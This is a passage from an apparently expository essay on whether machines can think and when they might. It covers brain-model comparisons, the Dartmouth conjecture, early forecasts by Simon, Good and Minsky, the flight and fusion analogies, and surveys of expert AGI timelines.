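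Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison. In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings of about 100 hours of everyday conversation from four epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. For each word, the team took a list of numbers, x, from inside an AI speech model and fitted a formula for the activity at each electrode,

y ≈ w · x + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They then tested the formula on conversations they had not used to fit it. Numbers from the part of the model that processes sound gave better predictions for areas involved in hearing and speaking, while numbers from its language part did better for areas that process language.

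This shows that the model and the brain contain some of the same information, arranged similarly enough for a simple formula to relate them. It doesn't show that they produce the information in the same way. A mercury thermometer and a digital one give almost identical readings because both respond to temperature, but they work quite differently. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found that in one well-known set of recordings, simple features such as a sentence's length and its position in a passage accounted for much of a language model's apparent similarity to the brain.

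Better evidence of a shared process would come from interfering with both systems and finding that they changed in the same way. For example, damage to corresponding parts might produce the same errors, or an extra task might slow both down at the same point. Searle, Block or Seth could still say that the model has the brain's organisation without the physical properties that matter. If the processes turn out to be very different, that would count against reproducing human thought in the strict sense, but not against thinking machines, because, as Turing remarked, machines might think differently from people.

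### What follows for the argument

If any of these systems thinks, people have already built a non-human thing that thinks, so the conclusion of the bare argument is true even if every earlier step is mistaken. A dualist, for example, could accept that Astra thinks and still deny that human beings are wholly physical. An actual case would also be enough to establish the materials step and the ability step as claims about what is possible.

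But the developers' success would support the argument itself less than one might expect, because they did not copy a brain. It would not show that the brain's workings are computable or that an emulation would think, so the argument could still be bad even if its conclusion is true.

If these systems match only the results of thought, the argument's weakest reading is true for the tasks where they do so. The stronger readings, that a machine could reproduce the processes of human thought or have experience, remain open. If language models do not think, that would not count against the stronger readings, because a simulated brain or a robot with something like a childhood still might.

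For reasoning alone, the first possibility seems more likely. It is hard to see how a system could find a new proof without reasoning, even if it reasons in an unfamiliar way. Whether such a system understands is more disputed, for the reasons discussed with the Chinese room. The scores reported here don't show whether a system has experiences, so Jefferson could accept all of them and keep his objection.

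## From possible in principle to buildable by us

Long before any computer could hold a conversation, AI researchers were confident that people could build a thinking machine. Some claimed only that such a machine was possible, while others described a method or gave a date. Human beings are good evidence that a thinking thing is possible, but much weaker evidence for any particular method or date.

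### The Dartmouth conjecture

The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues suggested that ten men study the subject for two months. The study would start from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it.

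"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" offers as a conjecture, not a proven result, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This implies a method, which is to describe each ability exactly and then write a program. The proposal gives no date for a machine as intelligent as a person. It aims only for a "significant advance" that summer on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts.

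The proposal doesn't use the brain as evidence that machines can think. Its closest remark to that argument is that if a machine can do a job, people can program a computer to simulate that machine. Combined with the premise that a human being is a machine, this remark provides most of the argument for thinking computers.

In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues allowed that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. The history of language models suggests that the hardware was the larger obstacle. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A leading computer of 1955, doing about 12,000 a second, would have needed about 100 trillion years. A better program might need far less computation,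 but nobody has found one.

No one had described human language exactly before language models learned to use it. A defender of the conjecture could say that a model's finished weights are the exact description, found by a computer instead of a person. That would defend the claim about possibility, but not the method of having people write the description first.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create." Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the lecture, which he wrote with Allen Newell. They drew their evidence from programs rather than brains. One program, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems using heuristics, rules of thumb for picking out promising steps so that the computer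 doesn't have to try them all.

Simon and Newell claimed to have a method, though they admitted that successful examples were "still very few". They made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. They gave no date for general intelligence, saying only that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people had tackled.

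IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year earlier, a program by William McCune had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Both results were roughly thirty years past Simon's deadline. When Rapaport wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). His assessment is generous, since the results support his predictions about what computers could do but not about when they would do it.

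In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) presents this as an example of overconfidence. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

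The context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests, because people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. If there are too few machines for all the work, it makes sense to use them for the accounts and have people dig. So Simon could consistently have meant that machines would be able to do every job, and if he did, he was wrong. He was more perceptive about which jobs would be hardest to automate.

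I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, came closer to deriving a date from the existence of human beings. In 1962 he observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. He inferred that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a baby would cost many times more, but one like the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. He guessed that all this would be done by 1978, for about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Even if evolution's timetable showed the relative difficulty of building a lizard and a Newton, it wouldn't show how long engineers would need to build either.

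Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, made more definite predictions over time. In 1961 he wrote that "we are on the threshold of an era" of intelligent problem-solving machines, as quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). In a longer extract on the blog Afflictor, he says his purpose is not to guess about the future. Elsewhere that year, however, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

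Minsky probably did not make the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In a *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot demonstration that, according to one of the robot's designers, never took place.

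Muehlhauser, Mitchell and Chalmers quote many other dated forecasts, including these.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 |
| Claude Shannon, 1961 | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971 to 1976 |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
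| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 |
| Shane Legg, 2008 | Machines pass human level | Mid-2020s |

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember bold ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected computing systems with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said longer. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". He thought the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He still believed AI was possible but admitted an essential part of the method was missing.

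### The brain as an existence proof

Later researchers used the human case more explicitly. In an interview in CodeProject's *DeepMind's founder says to build better computer*, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called the brain "the only existing proof we have" that general intelligence is possible. In Acumen's *Mind over matter*, he described it as the "sole proven example of general intelligence". Both remarks concern whether general intelligence is possible. Hassabis also draws on neuroscience for ideas about algorithms, which requires studying how the brain works, not just knowing that it works.

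The term "existence proof" comes from mathematics, where a proof can show that something exists without producing it. In the board game Hex, two players take turns to place stones, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win:

1. A game of Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the players has a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is the second player.
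3. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and afterwards follow the second player's strategy. An extra stone never does any harm in Hex.
4. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible. So the first player has it.

The proof doesn't show where to play, and nobody knows a complete winning strategy for the 14-by-14 board that Nash preferred. Brains are more helpful than the proof because engineers can examine them, but engineers still have to work out which features to copy.

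The brain also does some things that current systems can't. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Hassabis as saying that the brain is "far more sample-efficient" than modern AI and "doesn't need the entire internet to learn". Meta trained LLaMa-3.1 on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, hundreds of thousands of times as many as a child hears in ten years. Children therefore prove that a language can be learned from little data, but not that a network like LLaMa-3.1 can learn it that way.

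Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, raised a related doubt, taken from Dreyfus, about how much computation a thinking machine would need. Planets follow their orbits without solving equations, and a soap film settles into a shape of small area without calculating it. If the brain produces intelligent behaviour this way, a computer might need an infeasible amount of calculation to match it. Topper later decided that the argument fails. One reason to agree is that physical processes don't reliably solve hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dipped pegs held between glass plates into soapy water, and found that the film often missed the shortest network connecting them. Brains also settle for imperfect answers, and a computer could do the same. But the existence of brains doesn't show how much computation that would take.

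### Birds and the Sun

People knew from birds that things heavier than air could fly, yet this proved less than it seemed to. Imagine enlarging a bird by a factor of k in every direction. Its weight grows by k³ but its wing area only by k². Lift is proportional to the wing area times the square of the speed, so the larger bird must fly √k times as fast to stay up. The power it needs is roughly proportional to its weight times its speed, which gives

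k³ × √k = k^3.5.

A bird 20 times as heavy as another would need about 33 times the power to fly, but its muscles would be only 20 times as large. The heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20 kilograms, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. So a sceptic could accept that birds fly and still doubt that a machine could carry a person. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb used similar reasoning to argue that a useful flying machine was a long way off.

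The Wrights used very large fixed wings, a petrol engine and propellers rather than scaling up a bird. They did learn from watching how birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and built wings that twisted too. Flight is therefore an encouraging example for people who want to match the results of thought by other means. But it took a working machine to prove that such a design could carry a person.

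The natural example of fusion is even harder to copy. The Sun shows that joining light atomic nuclei releases energy, and its gravity holds the fuel together. Yet a cubic metre of its core produces less than 300 watts, about as much as a compost heap of the same size. The Sun is bright only because it is enormous. A useful reactor has to work differently, with another fuel and usually at temperatures above 100 million degrees, compared with about 15 million at the Sun's centre.

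The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, but engineers can't learn from it what a fusion power station would look like, what it would cost or when they would finish it. People achieved fusion in a bomb in 1952. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

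AI now resembles flight more than fusion in one respect, because engineers have built systems that do some of the work of thought without copying the brain. These systems are better evidence than the brain of what engineers can do. The comparison with fusion still fits abilities that nobody has yet reproduced, such as learning as much as a child does from as little experience.

### A defender without a timetable

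Chalmers accepted both the emulation argument and the evolutionary argument but did not infer that human-level AI was near. In 2010 he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These views are consistent, because the timescale in his arguments was centuries.

He acknowledged that his arguments do not show how people will first build AI. He listed direct programming and machine learning as possible methods, along with emulation and artificial evolution, and doubted only that direct programming would succeed. He rejected forecasts based on the growing speed of computers, because he thought the greatest obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them. Machine learning has since made much faster progress than he seems to have expected, although 2040 has not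 arrived and people disagree about what would count as human level.

Sean Carroll, who calls people machines that think, gives no date either. In an essay on his blog, Preposterous Universe, he acknowledges that AI has been much harder than many of its pioneers expected.

### Why researchers expected success too soon

In 2006, fifty years after the workshop, McCarthy summed up the field's history by saying, "AI was harder than we thought". Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames repeated overconfidence about AI partly on four fallacies.

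Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating a narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. Deep Blue fits the comparison, since it could only play chess. Language models fit it much less well, because training them to predict the next word also enabled them to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

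One mistake is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could do well on intelligence tests but lacked a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He suggested that people don't notice how difficult those older skills are because they evolved over a billion years. Mitchell gave holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement as examples of tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. Five years later, chatbots hold conversations well enough to pass as human, but no robot can yet do all the housework in an ordinary home.

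**Naming what programs do after human abilities can mislead people.** In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests, since a program may score high on a "reading comprehension" test by using statistical shortcuts. The warning is still useful now that companies sell "reasoning" models. It applies less to a new computer-checked proof, which is valid whatever anyone calls the program that found it.

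Mitchell questions the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, citing psychologists and neuroscientists who think that concepts depend on the body and that emotions are essential to intelligence. If they are right, copying only the brain would leave out something important. Language models are evidence that a system can do mathematics and discuss almost any subject without a body of its own. But they learned from the writing of people with bodies, so they don't show that bodies are irrelevant to how those abilities arise.

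These fallacies explain why a person might set a date too early. They aren't reasons to think machines will never be intelligent, and Mitchell doesn't claim they are. She expected the cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue, but funding had not collapsed by October 2026. Driverless taxis have begun carrying paying passengers in several cities, though much later and in fewer places than in the forecasts she criticised. Legg's forecast for the mid-2020s also looks much less foolish than it did when she quoted it.

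Forecasters can also be too cautious. Participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Many past predictions of when machines would think have proved too early, which is a reason for wide uncertainty but not for assuming that every new prediction is too early.

### What experts expect, and when

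Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when machines will reach some level of ability. Mitchell reports that in surveys published in 2016 and 2018, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The corresponding date, in answer to a similar question about fully automating every occupation, was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

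The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) distinguishes more clearly between whether AGI will arrive and when. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, half of the 80 percent, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The remaining 20 percent in the first forecast includes both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

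Surveys need to ask about consciousness separately. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median estimates were a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, a 70 percent chance that they would exist by 2100, and a 10 percent chance that they would never exist. AI researchers may be more inclined than others to believe in AI's potential, and few of them study consciousness.

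Philosophers are more divided. David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020, before the public release of ChatGPT, though not everyone answered every question. Asked which groups have some conscious members, about 39 percent accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, while 27 percent rejected this or leaned against it. Only about 3 percent included the AI systems of the time. The question about future systems had no deadline, so someone could say yes without expecting conscious AI soon.
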